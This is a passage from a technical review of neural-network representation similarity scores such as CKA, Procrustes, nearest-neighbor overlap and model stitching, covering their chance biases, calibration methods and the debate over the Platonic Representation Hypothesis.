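Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, had already found this weakness in a real network. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that used the remaining activations to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

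They counted the deletions as detected once a score showed a larger difference between the damaged layer and the original than between BERT models trained from different random starting weights.

| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected a difference, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on image networks, in which an average of 99% of the components had to be removed before CKA detected a difference.

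Projection-weighted CCA detected the deletions first, but it also exaggerated harmless differences. This version of CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model with different starting weights. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that a score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it changes little in response to other changes. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three scores across their tests.

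CKA was still somewhat useful for detecting the effects of deletions. When Ding and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the number of deleted components, its rank correlation with the loss of probe accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes. All the scores did much worse at predicting which fine-tuned models would fail on unusual inputs. On a test of numerical reasoning, the best correlation was 0.12. This is a bad sign for safety work, where researchers often worry about models that behave alike on ordinary inputs but differently on rare ones.

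### Whether the small components matter

*Normalized Space Alignment* holds that a good score should change when high-variance components are removed, but not when low-variance ones are. That is reasonable if low-variance components are mostly noise, but trained networks can also encode important information in them.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of bits. One question had an easy, linear rule and the other a hard, nonlinear one. The network answered both perfectly on new strings, and it used its last hidden layer in the same way for both. Yet the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the answer to the hard one for only about 5%. If each answer lay along a single direction, CKA would give the easy one at least 100 times as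 much weight.

This made comparisons between networks misleading. According to RSA, a network that computed both features was very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other. Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first and give them more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

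Fine-tuning could produce the same pattern. If a model learns a new and complicated behavior late in training, the features behind that behavior may have little variance, and CKA between the model before and after learning it could stay near 1.

A score that counted every dimension equally, regardless of variance, would not solve the problem, because it would mostly compare noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer are irrelevant to its behavior.

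### The same scores for differently organized networks

A high score can also hide how a network's units divide the work. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. They trained some normally and others with an extra goal that pushed each hidden unit to specialize in one digit. Both kinds classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

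The similarity scores did not distinguish the two groups. CKA with normally trained networks averaged 0.976 for both, and the small differences in RSA and Procrustes were not statistically significant. Bertram and colleagues then compared the units directly by treating each unit as a point, placed near other units that respond to the same inputs, and measuring how well the resulting shapes matched. On this measure, similarity dropped from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialized networks also used more separate sets of units for different digits.

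Part of the explanation is that CKA doesn't change when activations are rotated. Suppose one unit responds only to 3s and another only to 8s. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives two units that each respond to both digits, but CKA between the two versions is still exactly 1.

That is harmless for most purposes, but it matters to someone looking for the circuit behind a behavior or planning to switch off individual units. The evidence that the two kinds of network also behaved differently is weak. Average accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 28.2% for the specialized networks and 31.8% for the others, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. Bertram and colleagues write that their results do not invalidate the scores, and that nobody designed them to show that two networks use the same circuits.

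In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove that representation and function can change independently in two-layer linear networks. Such a network's output is $W_2W_1x$ for an input $x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. As in the argument for CCA, adjusting $W_2$ can undo any invertible change to the hidden representation, so the output stays the same. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly. Changing only $W_2$ alters the output but not the hidden representation.

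These networks have less freedom under some conditions. Among networks that solve a task equally well, those with the smallest total squared weights all have the same matrix of inner products between their representations of the inputs, and the training data fully determine that matrix. Braun and colleagues also show that networks need such task-specific representations to withstand noise in their weights, but not to withstand noise only in their inputs. Similarity scores are therefore more informative about networks whose training favored small weights or robustness to weight noise.

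Yamins and Nayebi go further and argue that for hard tasks the choice of score hardly matters. They prove that if a linear map plus a constant shift relates two networks at two adjacent layers, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the individual units must match one to one, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number whose nonlinear behavior the task requires. In a layer of 500 units, at least 80% must match if the task requires 400 of them, but the guarantee falls to 10% if it requires 50. Recognizing digits is an easy task, so many units probably don't have to match. The theorem also assumes that the linear match covers the whole representation, so the exact version does not apply to a model that has left out a component.

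### When the best-fitting model is not the true one

Many studies that compare models with brains or human behavior apply a fitted linear transformation to the model's activations before scoring them. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the model that scores best after this fitting is the correct one. Nobody knows which model is correct for real people, so they simulated experiments in which one of the candidate models had produced the data.

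Avitan and Golan used 20 vision models and a dataset of about 4.5 million human judgments. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation to each model so that it predicted these choices, and adjusted its randomness to match how often people disagree. Then they used one model to generate new choices, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked which model best predicted held-out choices.

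The model that had generated the data ranked first less than 80% of the time, even with 4.2 million simulated trials for fitting. With 100,000 trials, a more typical size, it ranked first less than half the time. The errors were systematic, with a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly ranking first on data that other models had generated. Using 500 principal components from every model, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, did not help.

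Restricting the transformation made the true model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting human choices. When a model can adapt more to the data, its success is weaker evidence about the representation it started with.

Avitan and Golan tested fitted predictions of behavior, not CKA, which has no weights to fit. They cite an earlier study by Han and colleagues in which CKA ranked the true network highest whenever it was among the candidates. That study used network activations without noise, which is a much easier setting. When the true network was missing, as the true model always is in research on real brains, CKA was poor at telling families of networks apart.

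### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

The best reply to these results is that CKA does measure something definite about decoding. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) treat a decoding task as a list $z$ of target values, one for each input. For a representation $X$, they choose weights $w$ to make the readout $Xw$ agree with $z$ while keeping the weights small. The best weights are proportional to $X^\top z$, so the readout is proportional to $XX^\top z = Kz$, where $K$ is the matrix of inner products that CKA uses. For a second representation with inner-product matrix $L$, the readout is proportional to $Lz$.

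The inner product of the two readouts measures how far they agree on this task. Now average over random tasks whose target values have equal variance and no correlation with one another:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Kz, Lz\rangle = \mathbb{E}\,[z^\top K L z] = \mathrm{tr}(KL) = \langle K, L\rangle.$$

This average is the numerator of CKA, which normalizes it using the corresponding averages for each representation with itself. A high CKA score therefore means that the best readouts from two representations, fitted with a penalty on large weights, agree on average.

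The 90/10 example shows both the guarantee and its limits. For a task that follows the smaller component, the model's readout is zero, so it has no agreement with the original representation's readout. But the original's readout for that task is small too, and contributes only 0.01 of the total of 0.82, so the average barely changes when a model loses the ability to do this task. Penalizing the size of the readout instead of the size of the weights gives a version of CCA, in which both components count equally. Choosing between CKA and CCA can therefore be seen as choosing how heavily to penalize large weights in whatever reads the representation.

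Harvey and colleagues also relate decoding to Procrustes distance. If both representations have a total variance of 1, $P$ is the Procrustes distance and $D^2$ is the average squared difference between readouts, then

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \le D^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R},$$

where $R$ is the participation ratio of $K - L$, or roughly the number of directions over which the difference is spread. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average. The reverse does not hold when $R$ is large. With $P = 1$ and $R = 100$, for example, $D^2$ is at most 0.03, even though the two representations are far apart by Procrustes. This agrees with what Cloos and colleagues found when they optimized both scores together on the Siegel recordings, where a high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high but a high CKA score left Procrustes free to vary widely.

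Researchers could replace average agreement across tasks with the worst case, and Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the task on which two representations agree least. But for centered data, the worst case over all possible tasks is never above zero, because a target with the same value for every input gives no readout from either representation. A worst case is useful only if it is limited to tasks that someone cares about, and Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing networks on a fixed set of targets. For instance, an auditor could compare two models' readouts of whether a statement is true. This covers only the variables the auditor thought to include, though, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that weakly represented features are hard to find without knowing in advance what to look for.

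## How model size and sample size distort evidence that networks converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues reason that a photograph and a sentence describing it are two records of the same reality, so a vision model and a language model that learn enough from such records should both end up with a model of that reality. They expect more convergence among more general models, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and among larger models, because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation.

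"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" begins by using the mutual nearest-neighbor score to compare how 78 vision models represent photographs of places. Models that did well on a benchmark of varied visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models' representations varied more.

Most of the later argument has been about the second comparison. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and treated each image and its caption as the same input. They again used the mutual nearest-neighbor score, with ten neighbors per input. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbor lists agreed with those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also did better on tests of common sense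 and mathematics.

If the hypothesis that networks converge is true, it may hardly matter whether developers train a model on text or images. But more capable models also tend to have more and wider layers, and width and depth can each raise the similarity score between networks that have nothing in common.

### Wide layers look similar by chance

Suppose two matrices, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ units, contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares their matrices of inner products among inputs, $K$ and $L$. Centering hardly matters here if $n$ is large. In both $K$ and $L$, each of the $n$ diagonal entries is the inner product of an input with itself. This is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is about $d$. The roughly $n^2$ other entries average zero, and their squares average $d$.

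Now multiply matching entries of $K$ and $L$ and add up. The diagonal contributes about $nd^2$. The other products are as often negative as positive, so they cancel. In the denominator everything is squared and nothing cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two unrelated layers score about 0.5 when each has as many units as there are inputs, and 0.89 when each has eight times as many. The entire score comes from the diagonal of the two similarity matrices, where each input is compared with itself.

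The inflation remains when two networks do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, widening two partly similar random representations pushes their CKA toward 1. If the score would be $s$ with unlimited inputs, the calculation above gives $(d + ns)/(d + n)$. These are the values for 1,024 inputs, with layer widths that span the range in the comparison of vision and language models:

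| Units per layer | CKA, unrelated | CKA, true value 0.25 | Nearest-neighbor score ($k = 10$), unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

In the last row, everything from no similarity to perfect similarity has to fit between 0.89 and 1.

Real activations are less evenly spread than random numbers, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs:

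$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two layers, which estimate how many directions their activations use. To derive it, average the centered matrix $L$ over all shuffles. All diagonal entries become equal and so do all the others, and because the rows of $L$ sum to zero, the result is $\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n-1)$ times the centering matrix. Its inner product with $K$ is $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n-1)$, and dividing by the lengths of $K$ and $L$ gives the formula. For the cat, dog and truck, both participation ratios are 1.6 and $n-1$ is 2, so the chance level is 0.8, the same as the average over the six possible pairings.

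A layer with 8,192 units whose activations use only about 100 directions has a chance level near 0.10 against a similar layer, far below the 0.89 given by the simple formula, which is closer to a worst case. Width still matters in trained networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differed mainly in width, always on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

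The nearest-neighbor score largely avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on width. If two networks are unrelated, the second network's list for an input is a random choice of $k$ from the other $n-1$ inputs, so each neighbor on the first network's list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being on the second's. With ten neighbors and 1,024 inputs, this chance level is just under 0.01.

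### The best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, which is common practice. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 possible pairs of layers, while models with 40 and 80 layers have 3,200.

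The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that if individual chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 384 lies about 3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 3,200 about 3.6. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of tries is smaller, but the maximum still grows with depth. In simulations with purely random layers, Gröger and colleagues got higher maximum CKA scores from models with 128 layers than from models with two. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not fully remove the difference.

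### Calibration by shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly, by breaking the link between images and captions and running the whole analysis again:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all of its layers, so that each image now goes with a random caption.
3. Compute all the layer pairs again and keep the highest score.
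4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Pool the real result with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, where $s$ is the real result, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

A shuffle removes the correspondence between the networks but preserves each network's own arrangement of inputs, including its width and outliers. If there was no correspondence to begin with, the real result is equivalent to one more shuffled result and has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This guarantee requires interchangeable inputs, so if the images come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

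For a single pair of layers, the correction does what it should. In the table above, the 1,024-unit layers with a true value of 0.25 score 0.625 against a chance level of 0.5, and (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) is 0.25 again. The 8,192-unit layers also come out at 0.25. (The actual procedure gives slightly less, because it subtracts a high percentile of the chance scores and not their average.)

Calibration can also change which of two model pairs looks more similar. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22, while a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes only 0.20.

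Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, made from 17 vision models and 12 language models, on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. For each score they asked how closely it tracked the capability of the language model:

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbor, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
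| Nearest-neighbor, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The raw CKA scores rose with model capability, but much of that trend disappeared after calibration, while the trend in the neighbor scores remained. All 204 pairs of vision and language models were still more similar than chance by both kinds of score. Gröger and colleagues describe the calibrated CKA scores as showing no systematic increase, although their correlation with capability is still moderate, at 0.45.

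Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends only on the exact distances between very close inputs. Its raw value was near 1 for all models, but no similarity remained after calibration. The models seemed to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. The researchers therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods.

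### Debiased CKA

Since the chance level of CKA comes from the diagonal, another remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentered matrices of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Debiased CKA replaces the inner product of $K$ and $L$ with

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

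and divides by $\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The last two terms in the brackets do the work of centering. The average over all shuffles is now exactly zero, and individual scores can be slightly negative. With 1,024 inputs, a typical chance score for one pair of layers is only about 0.0014 away from zero.

The correction makes a large difference where data are scarce. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 across that range, according to the approximation the paper uses, but debiased CKA stayed at zero.

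They then compared two image networks with recordings of people looking at pictures of objects, and repeated the comparison with the recordings in shuffled order. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, and it rose in almost the same way with the shuffled recordings, so the rise alone isn't evidence about the brain. The correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one for the brain scans (fMRI), and there was no difference for the magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA gave a small positive score for the fMRI scans in the correct order and about zero in every other case.

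Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA on random data. Unlike debiasing, calibration works for any bounded score and can correct for choosing the best layer. But debiasing needs no shuffles and doesn't subtract a threshold that differs between models.

Debiasing and calibration, however, give different impressions of convergence. In the comparison of 204 pairs, the correlation with capability was 0.86 for ordinary CKA and 0.65 for debiased CKA, which is weaker but still a clear trend. Calibrating debiased CKA reduced the correlation to −0.01. This drop is puzzling because debiased CKA already has a chance level of zero, so calibration against shuffled data should subtract almost nothing. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested four families of language models and found that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06. The two analyses used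 different models and measured the trend differently. Those differences could explain why the trends differed before calibration, but they are unlikely to explain why calibration had such different effects.

Debiasing reduces the bias in CKA but cannot remove it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no formula applied to a sample of inputs can estimate CKA without bias. They also object that a zero point found by resampling does not correct the bias that comes from observing only some of the possible inputs or, in brains, only some of the neurons. They propose using the squared distance between the two inner-product matrices, without CKA's division by their lengths. This distance has an unbiased estimator, whose error shrinks as inputs and neurons are added, at a rate that does not depend on how complicated the inputs are. However, the distance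 has no fixed maximum, and Xiong and colleagues do not argue that it is better than other scores in general.

### From 1,024 pairs to 15 million

The nearest-neighbor score has a low chance level, but it depends on the number of inputs in another way, because an input's neighbors can only come from the sample. Among 1,024 varied Wikipedia images, a photograph of a car may have no similar car to match. Its nearest neighbor in both models is then the same other vehicle, and the score counts this as agreement. With a million images, the nearest neighbor in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car, which lowers the score.

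In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the number of neighbors fixed while enlarging the collection from which neighbors were drawn. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a three-billion-parameter language model, and removed near-duplicates so that copies of the same picture would not inflate the overlap.

| Neighbors counted | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
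|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| $k = 1$ | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With 1,024 pairs, the two models shared between one and two of an input's ten neighbors on average. With 15 million pairs, they shared about one neighbor for every twelve inputs. That is still thousands of times the chance level, which falls to less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that this ratio is irrelevant, since two identical representations would agree about neighbors at every level of detail.

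Scores stayed much higher when both models were of the same kind. Two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so adding data does not automatically cause the fall.

The score between vision and language models was stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, at one neighbor for every hundred inputs. The original setting of ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs has nearly that ratio. Koepke and colleagues conclude that Huh and colleagues had measured agreement on broad categories. They make the same objection to the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis, because Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, and so counted the nearest 1% of a small and varied collection as local.

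When Koepke and colleagues used one million pairs and ten neighbors, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2. The trend came back when they counted 1% of the collection as neighbors.

They then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend line drawn through the older ones. That line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average agreement for every model. When capability was measured in two ways closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

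Short captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so missing information could explain some of the gap between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this by giving language models longer and longer descriptions of the images in ImageNet. Agreement with vision models rose at first but leveled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The apparent size of the remaining gap depends on the score. CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its level between two vision models, while RSA reached only 51–58%. The three strongest directions accounted for 80% of CKA's weight, so CKA mostly reflected the broad categories.

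### The replies about scale and captions

*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, attributes at least part of the fall to a change in the distances being compared. As the collection grows, each input's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it, so the score compares the two models over shorter distances. Scores for 1,000 and for a million inputs therefore measure similarity over different distances unless $k$, the number of neighbors, grows in proportion to the collection.

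The paper measured this on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With ten neighbors, the median score of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 on the smallest collection to 0.0085 on the largest. Each doubling of the collection cut their score by about a third, compared with 14% for two vision models and less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Unrelated models would lose half their score with each doubling. When the ratio of neighbors to inputs was fixed, the scores for ten and for a hundred neighbors were within 4% of each other.

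These measurements fit the account of Koepke and colleagues, who also describe the larger collections as a finer test. On that test, scores barely fell for the language models that differed only in starting weights. A change of scale explains why the score can fall, but it falls this far only if vision and language models place different inputs close together. The reply does help researchers interpret published scores, because a nearest-neighbor score means little without the ratio of neighbors to inputs. Two studies that used different ratios cannot directly contradict each other.

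A second reply came in November 2026. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were at fault. Many Wikipedia captions are short and say little about what is in the picture. They tested 21 language models against DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, on several sets of captioned images and compared the scores with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

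| Captions | Correlation between neighbor score and MMLU |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation of 0.66 stayed the same after calibration. The shortened captions did almost as well as the full ones, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Newer language models therefore follow the trend if the text describes the picture. But the trend varied with the ability tested. The correlation was stronger for a test of science questions (0.73) and was not significant for a test of mathematics, one of the two tests Huh and colleagues used.

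Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models had neighbor scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These pairs even scored higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together to match pictures with captions, so a high neighbor score is evidently different from the ability to match a picture with its caption.

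All of these results come from comparing ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 pairs. They count against the claim that the trend has stopped, but they don't show whether better language models also share more close neighbors with vision models.

### What the parties still dispute

The most technical disagreement is over whether CKA shows convergence after correcting for chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes part of the loss of the convergence trend to the order of steps in the calibration. The calibration compares the highest real score with the highest shuffled scores, which can come from different layers. For example, if one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40, the calibration compares 0.50 with a threshold of about 0.40 and gives a score of 0.17. Calibrated on its own, the first pair would score 0.44.

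This matters if the layer with the highest chance level changes as models grow. The paper computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models in four families:

| Family | Raw CKA | After calibration of the best layer pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster and the trend remained. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, calibration never changed the direction of the trend.

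This reopens the question but does not show that networks converge. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each layer pair before choosing the best one should have avoided the mismatch. The researchers predicted that this would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88. The results also depended on clipping extreme activations before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues had done. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, omitting this step changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in the nearest-neighbor score from 0.84 to −0.92. Outliers can therefore reverse a trend even in the score that had seemed the most robust.

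*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that agreement is confined to neighborhoods. It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, the $n$ inputs are connected into a minimum spanning tree by repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups. The score is the share of the tree's $n-1$ links that two models have in common. It rose with model size even after calibration.

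You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to match. Each shared link counted for $e^{-|\log(a/b)|/\tau}$, where $a$ and $b$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at a tolerance of 1 but for less than 0.0001 at a tolerance of 0.01. As they tightened the tolerance, agreement fell and the trend flattened, both for the tree and for the neighbor lists. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, at both scales, and much less on distances.

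*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the tree captures less global structure than it seems to, because it always contains each input's link to its nearest neighbor. On vision–language pairs, these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, still agreed more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. It is unclear whether that agreement grows with model size, since the one trend the paper reports for these links was not statistically significant.

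Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much similarity the hypothesis requires. Gröger and colleagues regard their version as a refinement, because networks that matched in every distance would also match in their neighbors. Koepke and colleagues argue that a shared representation has to include fine detail, and they would expect models trained on overlapping internet material to share broad categories anyway. Huh and colleagues themselves noted that a caption and a picture carry different information, which limits how closely models of text and images can agree. The strongest form of the hypothesis, in which all distances match, has the least support in these measurements, because agreement weakens whenever a score takes exact distances into account.

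## Networks that can be joined together may still encode different information

Huh and colleagues also cited stitching as evidence for convergence. In this method, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, researchers join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another. The combined network often still works. Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, without comparing distances or angles.

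### How stitching works

The sender network supplies the first layers, and the receiver network supplies the last layers. Researchers freeze the weights of both and train only a small joining layer between them. This layer is usually linear, so it can mix and stretch the sender's units but cannot do much computation. Image networks typically have the same set of units at every position in a grid, and the joining layer applies the same linear map at each position.

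Let $f$ be the sender's first layers, $g$ the receiver's last layers and $s$ the joining layer. The stitching penalty is the increase in error over the intact receiver:

$$\min_s \mathrm{error}(g \circ s \circ f) - \mathrm{error}(\text{receiver}).$$

A penalty near zero counts as high similarity.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argued that stitching is a better test than CKA. Irrelevant noise lowers CKA, but a joining layer can ignore it. The stitching penalty is also easy to interpret, because a penalty of 3% means a loss of three percentage points of accuracy. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, while CKA can only show that they differ. For example, stitching in the first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

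In a comparison between a network trained with labels and one trained without them, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Bansal and colleagues took results like this as support for what they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. To check that the joining layer alone could not explain the low penalty, they used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was then high, especially at later layers.

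### Color patches and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that they knew used different information. They gave each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its own background color, so that every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. Either the shape or the color is then enough to classify an image.

The receiver had learned from digits on randomly colored backgrounds, so it had to use shape. One sender, the color network, had learned only from plain patches of color. The researchers trained the joining layer on images where color and digit agreed. The receiver alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. With the color network's first layers in front of it, accuracy rose to 99.9%.

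A network trained on color might still pass some information about shape through its early layers. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on gray digits, then trained and tested the joining layer on plain color patches that contained no digits. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on gray digits, and the stitched network sorted the colors into the ten classes with 100% accuracy wherever they joined the two networks.

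They then removed the sender. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 training examples from each by adding a little noise. The shape-based receiver could use these artificial activations as successfully as real ones.

The next experiments used larger networks. One receiver had learned from Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures that forces networks to rely more on shape. Another classified birdsong from pictures of the sound. In each case the joining layer learned the sender's task, and Smith and colleagues compared the result with a demanding baseline, usually the receiver's accuracy on its own task:

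| Sender → receiver | Joined before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

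The birdsong result is weaker evidence than it seems. It beats the baseline only when the models are joined right before the final layer, where only a linear classifier remains of the receiver. A trainable linear layer followed by a fixed linear classifier can act as almost any linear classifier, so success there mostly shows that the sender's classes are easy to separate. The noise result is stronger evidence because the artificial activations passed through several of the receiver's blocks.

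Smith and colleagues also found results that contradict the idea that stitching identifies the better representation. Putting the color-patch network in front of the digit network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the reverse arrangement raised the color-patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each representation would have to be better than the other.

### Why clusters are enough

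Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one for each color, with centers $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$. For each digit, pick any activation vector that the receiver classifies as that digit, and call these $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$. Stack the centers as the rows of a matrix $C$ and the targets as the rows of $R$. If the ten centers are linearly independent, which is nearly certain for random vectors in a layer with hundreds of units, then

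$$M = C^\top (CC^\top)^{-1} R \quad\text{gives}\quad CM = R.$$

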